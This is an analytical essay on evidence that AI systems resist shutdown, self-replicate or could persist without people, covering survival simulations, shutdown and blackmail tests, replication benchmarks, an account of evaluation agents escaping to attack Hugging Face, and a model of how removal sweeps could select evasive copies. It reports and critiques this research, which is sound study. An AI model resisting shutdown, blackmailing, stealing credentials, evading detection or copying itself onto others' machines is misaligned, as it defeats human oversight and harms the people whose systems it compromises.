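The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without telling them to survive. But they explained in the prompt that agents without energy "die", offered the option to "attack and kill", and listed each agent's age, descendants and attackers. They also asked for the agent's "thoughts and feelings". These details made survival a recognizable theme even for a model with no survival instinct.

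Agents running on GPT-4o-mini, given plenty of food and unable to share or attack, reproduced so readily that their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this reflects an intrinsic reproductive drive. However, "reproduce" was one of only six main actions available, so an agent choosing at random would have picked it often. The researchers didn't run the other models in this experiment because the growing population made it too expensive.

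In a longer run of 1,000 steps, with a limit of 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared a lot and occasionally attacked. GPT-4.1-mini agents tried to reproduce often and shared little. Once the GPT-4.1-mini agents had enough energy, they mostly stayed where they were, while the GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

In the harshest tests, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side, each with 20 units of energy, in a world with no food. They also ran these trials with one extra sentence in the prompt telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In another experiment, they told agents to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps, but the route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model attacked or went for the treasure.

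| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Went through the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 83 |

When the route was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini fetched the treasure every time, so the poison changed the behavior of several of them. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have survival instincts, probably absorbed from human writing.

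Only GPT-4o clearly did both things expected of a model with a general survival instinct, killing to stay alive and avoiding the poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials, yet walked into the poison every time it was told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to enter the poison, but gave away energy in 83 per cent of its standard food trials, when it had almost none. These look more like responses to particular situations than a single drive. Refusing to cross the poison could even be a sensible judgement about the task, since an agent that died could not bring back the treasure.

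The number of trials was also very small. Masumori and Ikegami don't state it, but every percentage in their results is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages and spreads they report for sharing also fit six trials per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the "game" sentence and in one with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, their table shows the attacks disappearing under the game prompt, but their text describes the opposite.

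They also say that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent trials and always obeyed the order to cross the poison.

### Survival Games and its simulated humans

*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts a robot and two simulated humans, the robot's owner and a neighbour, in an isolated town with too little food. The paper describes the humans in one place as following fixed rules and in another as running on GPT-4o.

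Each of the three started with 15 units of food, enough to stay healthy for five days at three units a day, and could get more only from the others. An agent that ate less than three units in a day lost health points equal to the shortfall, so one with three points left would die after a day without food. The robot ran on one of five models: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, o4-mini or GPT-3.5-turbo. Chen and colleagues ran each setting three times, for about six simulated days.

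Unlike in Masumori and Ikegami's experiment, the prompt told the robot to survive. It said "Avoiding death is always your top priority" and pointed out that the robot could take other people's food by robbing or stealing. It also described the robot as a loyal servant who should help its owner. The experiment therefore tests how models balance conflicting instructions when food is short, and can't show whether they would value survival without being told to.

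A language model checked the records for wrongdoing. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.33 violations per run, mostly spying, which could be as minor as watching the owner for chances to get extra food. DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini averaged less than one, and the other two models had none. No robot killed or stole in these runs.

The robots were also bad at staying alive. Those running on GPT-4o died after two days on average, with 12 of their 15 units of food uneaten. Those running on DeepSeek-R1 lasted longest, at 3.33 days, and still left more than 8 units. The simulated humans also often starved while they still had food. Because agents told to survive often failed to eat, their behavior is weak evidence of how they would compete for survival.

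Chen and colleagues then made the program automatically feed agents that were about to starve but still had food. None of the four models tested this way committed any violations. When the researchers added a prompt designed to override the models' safety training, the totals rose to between 181 and 244 violations. GPT-4o, which had committed none in the original runs, had the highest total.

In a last experiment, the robot started with no food, its owner with 10 units and the neighbour with 100, and the researchers examined only the robot's plan for the first day. Over ten repetitions, DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 36 violations, including 17 of stealing. o4-mini's contained two, and DeepSeek-V3's contained none. Adding an instruction to behave ethically eliminated all the violations. Across these experiments, the wording of the prompt affected the robot's behaviour far more than hunger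 did, so whoever writes an agent's instructions has a good deal of influence over how it treats people when resources run short.

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, extended these simulations by placing language-model agents in another grid world. The agents traded most when resources were moderately scarce, and less when conditions were easier or harder. Pressure to reproduce eliminated aggression. This is the opposite of what a simple link between Darwinian competition and violence would predict, although a world with different rules might produce a different result.

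Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, moved from closed grids to agents with lasting memory, network access and the ability to make payments. They surrounded a language model with separate processes for memory, perception and evaluation, plus a budget that works like a metabolism. They write that this budget "makes persistence normative", meaning that staying in operation becomes part of what the system is supposed to do. If such an agent works to keep itself running, the most obvious explanation is that its designers built it to do so.

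### Tests of resistance to shutdown

In the best-known test, as Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 read fictional emails which implied that a supervisor was having an affair and would shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that most of the models in such tests resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. Instructions not to do so made this behaviour less common but didn't eliminate it. The researchers stressed that the scenarios were artificial and that they hadn't seen the same behaviour in real use.

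Other tests interrupt a model during a task. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown lowered the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A more emphatic instruction to put shutdown ahead of every other instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent.

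Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same setting to find out why the model resisted shutdown. The model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers stated clearly that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped. Thorstad adds that it also stopped in three leading models when the researchers said that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

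That last result is hard to explain by a fear of death, since being wiped and replaced is about as close to death as a model can come. A model whose goal is to get the work done has less reason to resist if a better one will take over. But *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that in the earlier tests, models resisted more when told they would never run again. Giving models a reason may matter as much as the threat itself, or they may be reacting to small differences in wording.

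Critics think it is too generous to attribute the models' behaviour to ambiguity. In the discussion below *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one commenter suggested that the models recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but that this isn't enough to make them override an explicit order. Another distinguished between a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which a model protects the task it has just been given, and a general tendency to preserve itself whenever it can. The shutdown results are consistent with the narrow form and don't rule out the general one.

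Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation for blackmail. The forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* notes that some models blackmailed when they faced only the threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, and some continued despite explicit warnings. But in simple shutdown scenarios without conflicting goals, the models complied every time. In an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 published in December 2024, Apollo Research found that attempts to avoid replacement became much rarer without strong instructions to pursue a goal, but didn't stop.

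Another approach is to ask a model whether its owner should replace it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a company should retire the system or fight to keep it, to avoid mistaking a model's general tendency to agree for self-interest. This method can reveal biased advice, which matters if companies consult AI systems about buying AI systems, but it can't show what a model would do if the company ignored its advice.

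Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations and that future ones probably will too. He doesn't think the evidence supports the claim that they would resist when their actions were causing a catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues studied one harmless task, and most of the persistent resistance came from a single model.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of dangerous behaviour in AI. Three reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole behaviour and would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored highly on the last criterion. The reviewers rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. The review covers systems available up to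 mid-2025, which are no longer the most capable. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues also warn that the most realistic tests may be too dangerous for responsible researchers to run.

### Role-play, awareness of tests and apparent deception

Boudry attributes the blackmail to the fact that language models are very good at continuing a story, and the test gave Claude a story in which every detail pointed to blackmail. In the story, sympathetic colleagues even lamented the coming shutdown as if a friend were about to be executed. Boudry quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will produce text to match, just as it would produce romance in a romance novel.

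Quanta Magazine makes a similar criticism of a test that Hinton summed up as "They want to survive like we do." The researchers told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. It then read emails saying that the company was shutting it down because the company no longer shared that aim, and explaining how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. A model that follows such strong hints may only be doing what it appears to have been asked to do.

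Müller and his co-authors disagree, arguing that deception already emerges from training and that AI systems may soon use it to gain leverage over humans. Boudry replies that this only looks like deception, since a deployed model's spread doesn't depend on whether its lies succeed.

The disagreement is partly about what "deception" means. If deception requires an evolutionary interest, then by definition a language model that has never undergone blind selection can't deceive anyone, whatever it writes. Boudry's explanation is about the behaviour's origin, and the blackmail email would harm its recipient just as much wherever it comes from. He concedes that role-play which works like deception is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to people's email and bank accounts.

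If role-play explains the behaviour, changing the story should change it. GPT-4o fits this, since it seemed to become much less violent when the prompt called the world a game. Masumori and Ikegami instead interpret this result as a hint that the aggression came from a real survival instinct that a game didn't trigger. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with both prompts. Even if the behaviour is role-play, a role can be stable. Developers train models to play a particular assistant across millions of conversations, and if that character habitually resisted replacement, the habit would be difficult to distinguish from a disposition of the model itself.

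Models may also recognise that they are in a test. This could bias the results in either direction, because a model might play along with an obviously fictional plot or behave better than it would unobserved. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for such situational awareness "weakly implausible", but the rating becomes "highly implausible" if they score the studies more strictly and could become "weakly plausible" if they score them more generously. The studies that found awareness couldn't distinguish a model's knowledge of its situation from text it had memorised.

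Some evidence comes from outside these staged scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. They stole credentials, moved their control system between public services and used short-lived machines to evade detection, which another reader of Boudry's essay called functional self-preservation. The intrusion was real, so it can't be dismissed as fiction. But evading detection also helped the agents continue what they were doing, so their behavior fits the narrow form of instrumental convergence better than a general wish to survive.

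### Why this isn't evidence of selection

For natural selection to favor self-preservation, versions of an AI system would have to differ in how strongly they resist shutdown and pass that difference on, and the more resistant versions would have to leave more copies as a result. Hendrycks's claim that self-preservation increases fitness would require the same conditions. Boudry applies this standard to deception, which would have to help deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations.

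Masumori and Ikegami's world has births and deaths but doesn't meet this standard, because all the agents in a population, including offspring, ran on the same model with the same basic instructions. A GPT-4o agent that killed its neighbour and reproduced didn't pass on a more aggressive version of GPT-4o. Aggression could become more or less common as conditions changed, but selection had no inherited differences in aggression to act on. *Survival Games* had no reproduction.

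The shutdown tests compare finished models, and the differences between them could have many causes. Grok 4 resisted shutdown more than GPT-5 under the same instructions, but different companies built them with different training data and methods. To show selection for resistance, researchers would need to follow related models over several releases and check whether the more resistant ones left more descendants. They would also have to separate selection from the effects of training, which can increase or reduce resistance within a single generation.

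A laboratory experiment would be easier. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, profitable agents passed on slightly reworded prompts. Researchers could rerun it and occasionally order agents to stop work. If agents that ignored the order earned more and were copied more often, resistance should spread over generations. A comparison market that copied agents at random would show how much of the change was due to selection. The result would still depend on the experimenters' payment rule, but it would at least involve inheritance, unlike the survival simulations and shutdown tests.

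## Whether AI systems could reproduce and persist without people

If an AI system ignores an order to stop, people can usually still turn off the computer it runs on. They lose that option once the system has working copies on machines they can't find or don't control. For those copies to form a lineage that lasts and evolves without human help, as in the ecosystem scenario, they would need:

1. their own weights, so that no company can cut them off from the model;
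2. computers able to run those weights;
3. money to pay for the computers, or stolen access to them;
4. the ability to survive people's attempts to remove them;
5. differences between copies that affect how well they spread and that later copies inherit.

Copies could persist without inherited differences, but they couldn't adapt through natural selection. To run independently, they would need the model's weights. An agent that uses a company's model over the internet can copy its own program to a hundred machines, but all the copies stop working when the company closes the account.

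In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, considered agents that acquire resources, multiply and evade shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a large population once they are capable enough. Air, Volkov and colleagues write in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that until recently leading models couldn't complete every step needed to replicate. They also distinguish whether a system can replicate, which is all that most experiments measure, from whether it tries to.

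### Laboratory tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a benchmark called RepliBench. RepliBench divides self-replication into 20 groups of tasks, such as obtaining money and computing power, obtaining model weights, installing a copy, and keeping access to the machine it runs on. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given ten attempts at a task, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 groups.

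AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at installing copies and keeping access, which a lineage would have to do in every generation.

RepliBench tests these skills separately, but a real system would need to use them all in sequence. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four only 13 per cent of the time. It would also have to avoid detection. AISI considers current models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate or would try to.

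*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole process at once. The researchers connected 32 models to a simple agent program and told each system to create a running copy of itself in a separate container, an isolated environment that behaves like another computer. They supplied the login details, but the system had to work out how to transfer its files, install missing software and start the copy.

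Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and two succeeded in seven of them. One model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Systems built on stronger models tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.69 between success and a score for general ability. But both containers were on one server in the researchers' laboratory, and nobody tried to stop the copying.

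In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting. In the main trials, the prompt explicitly told the systems to replicate. Pan and colleagues also gave systems an unrelated task, during which the systems came across a plan to shut them down. They report that in some cases the system then copied itself without being told to.

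Other evidence about whether models try to replicate is mixed. According to Air and colleagues, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) found that more than half of the models it tested attempted to replicate when they were under operational pressure and controlled a computer cluster. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Some situations seem to prompt replication attempts, but there is little sign of a general tendency to make them.

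### Copying onto machines the agent must break into

Air and colleagues made the task harder by giving the agent no access to the target machine. In more than 1,000 runs, agents had to break into a server, copy a model to it and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The researchers gave each server one simple weakness and told the agent which server to attack.

Models refused the task in many runs. Results are usually reported without these refusals, but the table also gives the share of all runs that succeeded.

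| Model | Whose weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals (%) | Success, all runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 19 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 33 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 16 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 81 | 72 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 33 | 15 |

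The success rate rose from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4 to 81 per cent for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later. Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well Claude can install another company's AI on a machine it has broken into, which is a worrying skill but not reproduction. The best rate for a model that copied itself was 33 per cent.

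In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy started the next attack. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The researchers stopped it after the third copy.

Most chains wouldn't get that far. In a separate test with Qwen3.5-122B, replicas made the next copy in 9 per cent of runs at the second step and 6 per cent at the third, again excluding refusals. At 9 per cent, a replica needs about 11 attempts on average to make one copy. If someone removes it before it has made that many attempts, the lineage will tend to die out.

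Palisade Research, which carried out the study, also published a simulator that projects what would happen if agents spread this well on the real internet. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Claude Opus produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours in the simulation, which means doubling about every 53 minutes from a single copy. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines, and the researchers describe the result as an upper limit rather than a realistic forecast.

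A copied model needs a server with powerful graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large AI models, and only a small share of servers on the internet have them. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They didn't test this step.

A lineage could also rent computers. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, a processor able to run the two smaller Qwen models rents for $1–2 an hour. A copy would have to earn or steal roughly $700–1,400 a month to stay in operation, and more to pay for offspring. RepliBench includes tasks on obtaining money, but success at one of them doesn't show that a system could pay its rent every month.

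Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, described such test environments as "like soft jelly". In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. This objection is strong for an ordinary office but weaker for a company that works with AI, where large transfers of weights are routine. Such companies are also the most likely to own suitable GPUs.

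### Small models on cheap devices

A lineage wouldn't need expensive servers if small models could spread between household devices. In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on this possibility, based on three experiments.

In one test, researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion weights among them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, writing a 1,000-token plan takes about 43 minutes, and an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to infect its next device would take about three days.

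The second experiment tested whether small models could get an AI model running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion weights succeeded on eight of nine types, ranging from small developer boards to Mac computers.

For the third, the researchers released an agent into a closed network of eight simulated Android devices with no password protection. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. As Tom's Hardware explains, it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* incorrectly describes this as the model copying itself, but GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, far too many for the simulated devices.

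In these experiments, only models too large for cheap devices could complete the sequence. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic expects models small enough for such devices to complete it by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. This extrapolation applies to a network with some security measures removed.

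Hintze found a similar gap when he asked language models to write a program that trains a new model to produce the same program. Five of nine leading models and two of seven mid-sized open-weight models succeeded, but none of the eighteen models he ran on local hardware did. The smallest model that succeeded was 45 times larger than the one he had the resources to reproduce by training. He estimates that training 100 reasonably faithful offspring of even that smaller model would take about four and a half years on one high-end consumer graphics card.

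Cybersecurity experts disagreed about how serious Anthropic's findings were. Ciaran Martin, who once led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the report, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the scenario but warned against treating it as a prediction.

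AI systems could plausibly spread through household devices, partly because criminals already spread ordinary software this way. Scripps News mentions Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes. Anthropic expects an AI version to take days to double in size. If it doubled every three days and never met resistance, it would grow from one device to two million in about nine weeks. That is slow for malicious software and would give defenders time to notice it.

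### Whether the copies would inherit differences

Exact copies of a model's weights can't evolve, so variation would have to come from something else, such as the settings, instructions and memory used with them.

Some variation appears without anyone planning it. For example, Air and colleagues' agents gave each replica different start-up scripts and settings. But such differences matter to evolution only if the replicas pass them on, and these agents worked out the set-up from scratch each time.

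Anthropic came closer to inheritance by letting copies read notes left by earlier copies. The success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones, according to Scripps News. This improvement doesn't require selection. If every copy learns from its predecessors' mistakes, the population improves even when no copy leaves more offspring than another. The Price equation includes this kind of change in its transmission term. Selection could add to this improvement if branches kept different notes and those with better notes spread faster.

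A lineage could also fine-tune each copy of its weights on a set of examples that it inherits and alters. Hintze considers this the remaining route for large models, but he has not tested it and knows of no one who has. Of the five requirements, inherited differences that improve spreading have the least experimental support.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the incident report it published in August. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates OpenAI's public disclosure to 21 July.

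METR's investigation, also published in August, found that the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were clearly out of control, and they met some of the requirements for an uncontrolled lineage, since they had stolen access and could evade detection for a time. But OpenAI had started all of them, and as far as is publicly known, none made a working copy of its model on a machine outside the company's control. OpenAI could therefore end the population by stopping its own agents, which would not have stopped copies running on other people's machines.

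The agents also didn't compete to leave descendants. One may well have learned a technique from another through the message board, so useful ideas could spread among them. But natural selection would have required agents that used a technique to produce more successors, and those successors to inherit it. If OpenAI had later trained a model to imitate the most successful agents, their behaviour could have passed to a new generation, but through selective breeding by OpenAI.

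In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left the environment connected. The models therefore hadn't broken out of a closed environment. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package written by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The package was an ordinary program, so the model didn't reproduce in this case either.

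### Why imperfect removal can breed resistance

If an AI lineage established itself, imperfect attempts to delete it would select for variants that are harder to delete, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, as quoted by Boudry, write that imperfect containment "is bound to undermine its own efficiency".

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, of which 1 per cent are hard to detect. A sweep removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of the hard-to-detect ones, leaving 99 ordinary copies and 50 hard-to-detect ones. The sweep has removed 98.5 per cent of the population, but the hard-to-detect share has risen from 1 to 34 per cent.

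What happens next depends on how fast the survivors multiply. Let g be the growth factor, the number of copies that each survivor has become by the time of the next sweep, and let s be the share of a variant that survives a sweep. In each cycle the variant's numbers change by a factor of

g × s

If each copy of a variant produces fewer than one new copy on average, the variant's population shrinks and eventually dies out. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for outbreaks, which fade when the average case causes fewer than one new case.

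Only 1% of ordinary copies survive each sweep (s = 0.01), so their number falls unless each survivor becomes more than 100 copies before the next one. Half of the hard-to-detect copies survive (s = 0.5), so their number falls only if the growth factor g is below 2. If g is 1.5, their number falls by a quarter from one sweep to the next, and the last of them should disappear after about 17 sweeps.

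With a growth factor of 3, the product is 1.5, but the campaign seems to be working at first. The population falls from 10,000 to 447 after the first sweep and regrowth, and to 234 after the second. By then nearly every copy is hard to detect, so the population starts to grow. It reaches 338 after the third cycle and passes its original size after the twelfth.

The resistance argument is correct that imperfect removal changes which copies survive, but to succeed, removal only has to keep g × s below 1 for the variant that is hardest to remove. Stopping the sweeps wouldn't help, because both kinds of copy would then spread unchecked.

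Defenders can also reduce g by sweeping more often. If copies double every three days and sweeps come every ten days, each survivor becomes about ten copies before the next sweep, which must then remove more than 90 per cent of the hardest variant. With daily sweeps, removing 21 per cent is enough. The ten-day interval comes from Air and colleagues, who cite it as the median time companies take to detect an intrusion. Their agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy.

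Early action also makes it more likely that a sweep will catch every copy, because there are fewer to find. If only three copies are hard to detect and the sweep has an independent one in two chance of catching each, it has a one in eight chance of catching all three. With 50 such copies, the chance is practically zero.

The example assumes that copies inherit whatever makes them hard to detect. If a copy survives only because it happens to be on a computer that nobody monitors, the copies it makes on other computers will be as easy to find as any others. The population would then regrow with much the same mixture as before, and each sweep would work as well as the last.

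Evasion may also slow reproduction, for example if a copy sends its weights slowly to avoid attention. If the hard-to-detect variant had a growth factor of 1.8, compared with 3 for ordinary copies, its growth factor multiplied by the fraction of its copies that survive would be 0.9, and both kinds would die out.

### Antibiotics and forty years of computer viruses

Antibiotic resistance shows that selection can let a population survive determined efforts to eliminate it, but bacteria have advantages AI copies would lack, such as their enormous numbers. A drug also stays chemically the same from one dose to the next, whereas defenders can change their detection software overnight.

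Smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated, and its history suggests what successful removal requires. It had no animal host, its rash made most cases visible, and an effective vaccine blocked its spread. Health workers found nearly every case, and no variant arose that could escape them. An AI lineage on unmonitored devices would be harder to find.

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing analogue to feral AI. Brain, usually counted as the first virus for IBM personal computers, appeared in 1986, so defenders have had forty years of experience. He says the author of a new virus has a temporary advantage, but defenders update their protection long before every computer is infected. He expects feral AI to follow the same pattern, with well-behaved AI systems helping to hunt it down.

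No virus has taken over the internet, but defenders haven't eliminated malware either. The Korea Times notes that botnets have existed since the internet's early days. Malware can persist on cheap devices because their makers often provide no security patches. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. Anthropic recommends making systems harder to infect while preparing for a world in which AI replicators are "here to stay", according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*.

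The comparison with computer viruses is less reassuring about adaptation. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid recognition, but human programmers make most of the important improvements, so the forty-year contest over viruses has been mainly between groups of people. An AI replicator that could find new weaknesses and rewrite its own tools would not have to wait for a programmer to improve it.

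In other respects, AI copies are easier to contain than computer viruses. A virus may be smaller than a photograph, while the Qwen model that Claude installed is about 119 gigabytes and takes more than two and a half hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second. Running it also ties up expensive processors, whose owner may notice a higher electricity bill or slower programs.

Boudry thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if it improved itself so fast that it won before anyone could respond. Otherwise he expects a lasting arms race. This seems reasonable for a lineage that runs on other people's computers, but even a population that never threatened human extinction could keep stealing money and damaging essential systems for decades.

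There is also some disagreement about how docile a feral AI lineage would be at first. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that humans bred. AI systems selected for docility might also remain fairly docile. But people can remove an open-weight model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and there is no similarly quick way to undo the effects of breeding in dogs. Someone who released a replicator on purpose would have good reason to remove its safety training first.

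Müller and his co-authors compared a possible escape to a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection for transmission in animals, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues accept this difference, but say the cases are similar because people knew the possible routes to a new disease before the pandemic and could have regulated them more strictly. They claim only that the ability to replicate would allow a move to the ecosystem scenario, not that the replication experiments show evolution.

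### Chips, electricity and repair

A copy of a model can run without the company that trained it, but it still needs electricity and working hardware. Hintze argues that it still counts as a replicator, because no organism makes everything it needs. A virus evolves even though it depends on its host for nearly all the machinery it needs to reproduce.

An AI lineage that runs on human-run computers depends on people as a parasite depends on its host. If it did enough damage to stop people from generating electricity or making chips, it wouldn't survive for long, so it couldn't lastingly replace people while it still depended on them. Selection wouldn't necessarily prevent such damage, because a variant that spreads fast now can succeed even if its spread later ruins the conditions it needs.

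Without people, the power supply would fail first, because electricity grids need operators, fuel deliveries and crews to repair storm damage. Data centres have backup generators, typically with enough fuel for a few days at most. Solar panels and batteries could keep some machines running for years, but without repairs fewer would work each year.

Replacing the machines would be harder. Companies generally plan to use a server for about five or six years. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, most of them in Taiwan. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the chips' smallest features, and each of those machines contains parts from hundreds of other firms. The factories also need very pure chemicals and water, and engineers to keep the process working.

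AI systems could run on older chips, which are simpler to make, but they would need more of them, and even a factory for older chips relies on mines, chemical plants and transport. To persist without people, AI systems would have to run a large part of the industrial economy, which is much harder than copying their own files.

### Robots that feed, grow and build

Researchers have given robots some of the abilities that physical independence would require. EcoBot II, which a team in Bristol built in the 2000s, got its energy from dead flies. Bacteria in its fuel cells digested the flies and released electrons, but the current was so weak that the robot moved a few centimetres at a time, with long pauses to store energy. A later version, EcoBot III, could also take in food and water and expel waste. People built both robots and provided their surroundings and food, and neither robot could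 make or replace a part.

*Robot Metabolism* (2025), by Philippe Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University, describes rod-shaped modules that can lengthen, shorten and join together with magnets. The modules assembled into larger robots, which could add more modules to grow or to replace failed ones. One robot picked up an extra module, used it like a walking stick and moved downhill about two thirds faster. But people had made every module, including its motors, battery and controller, so the robots grew by reusing manufactured parts.

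EcoBot could get energy from natural food but couldn't grow, and Columbia's robots needed factory-made parts to grow. An animal turns the plants or other animals it eats into both energy and its own tissue. No robot comes close to making a motor or a computer chip from materials it finds in a forest.

A self-replicating factory would do this at a larger scale. In 1980 a NASA study proposed landing a "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes on the Moon, where it would use local rock and sunlight to build a copy of itself in about a year. Its designers used "closure" to mean the share of its own needs that a factory can meet. They thought closure above 90 per cent might be achievable, with Earth supplying the remaining parts, such as electronics. Nobody has built such a factory. The parts from Earth would be the hardest to make, and the factory could not reproduce without them.

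The nearest existing machines have much lower closure. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer from the 2000s, can print many of its own plastic parts, but people buy the motors and electronics and assemble the printer. The Japanese company Fanuc uses robots to build robots, and parts of its factory have reportedly run unattended for weeks. The robots still depend on suppliers for materials and components, and on engineers for maintenance and new designs.

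AI could speed up progress on all of this by designing robots and managing construction. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe AI systems first directing human workers, with robots taking over the physical work later. AI would still depend on people in the first stage. An AI lineage with money could similarly maintain its own hardware by hiring technicians and paying electricity bills through ordinary companies, and the workers might not know they were working for an AI.

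## Competition between humans and AI for energy, land and income

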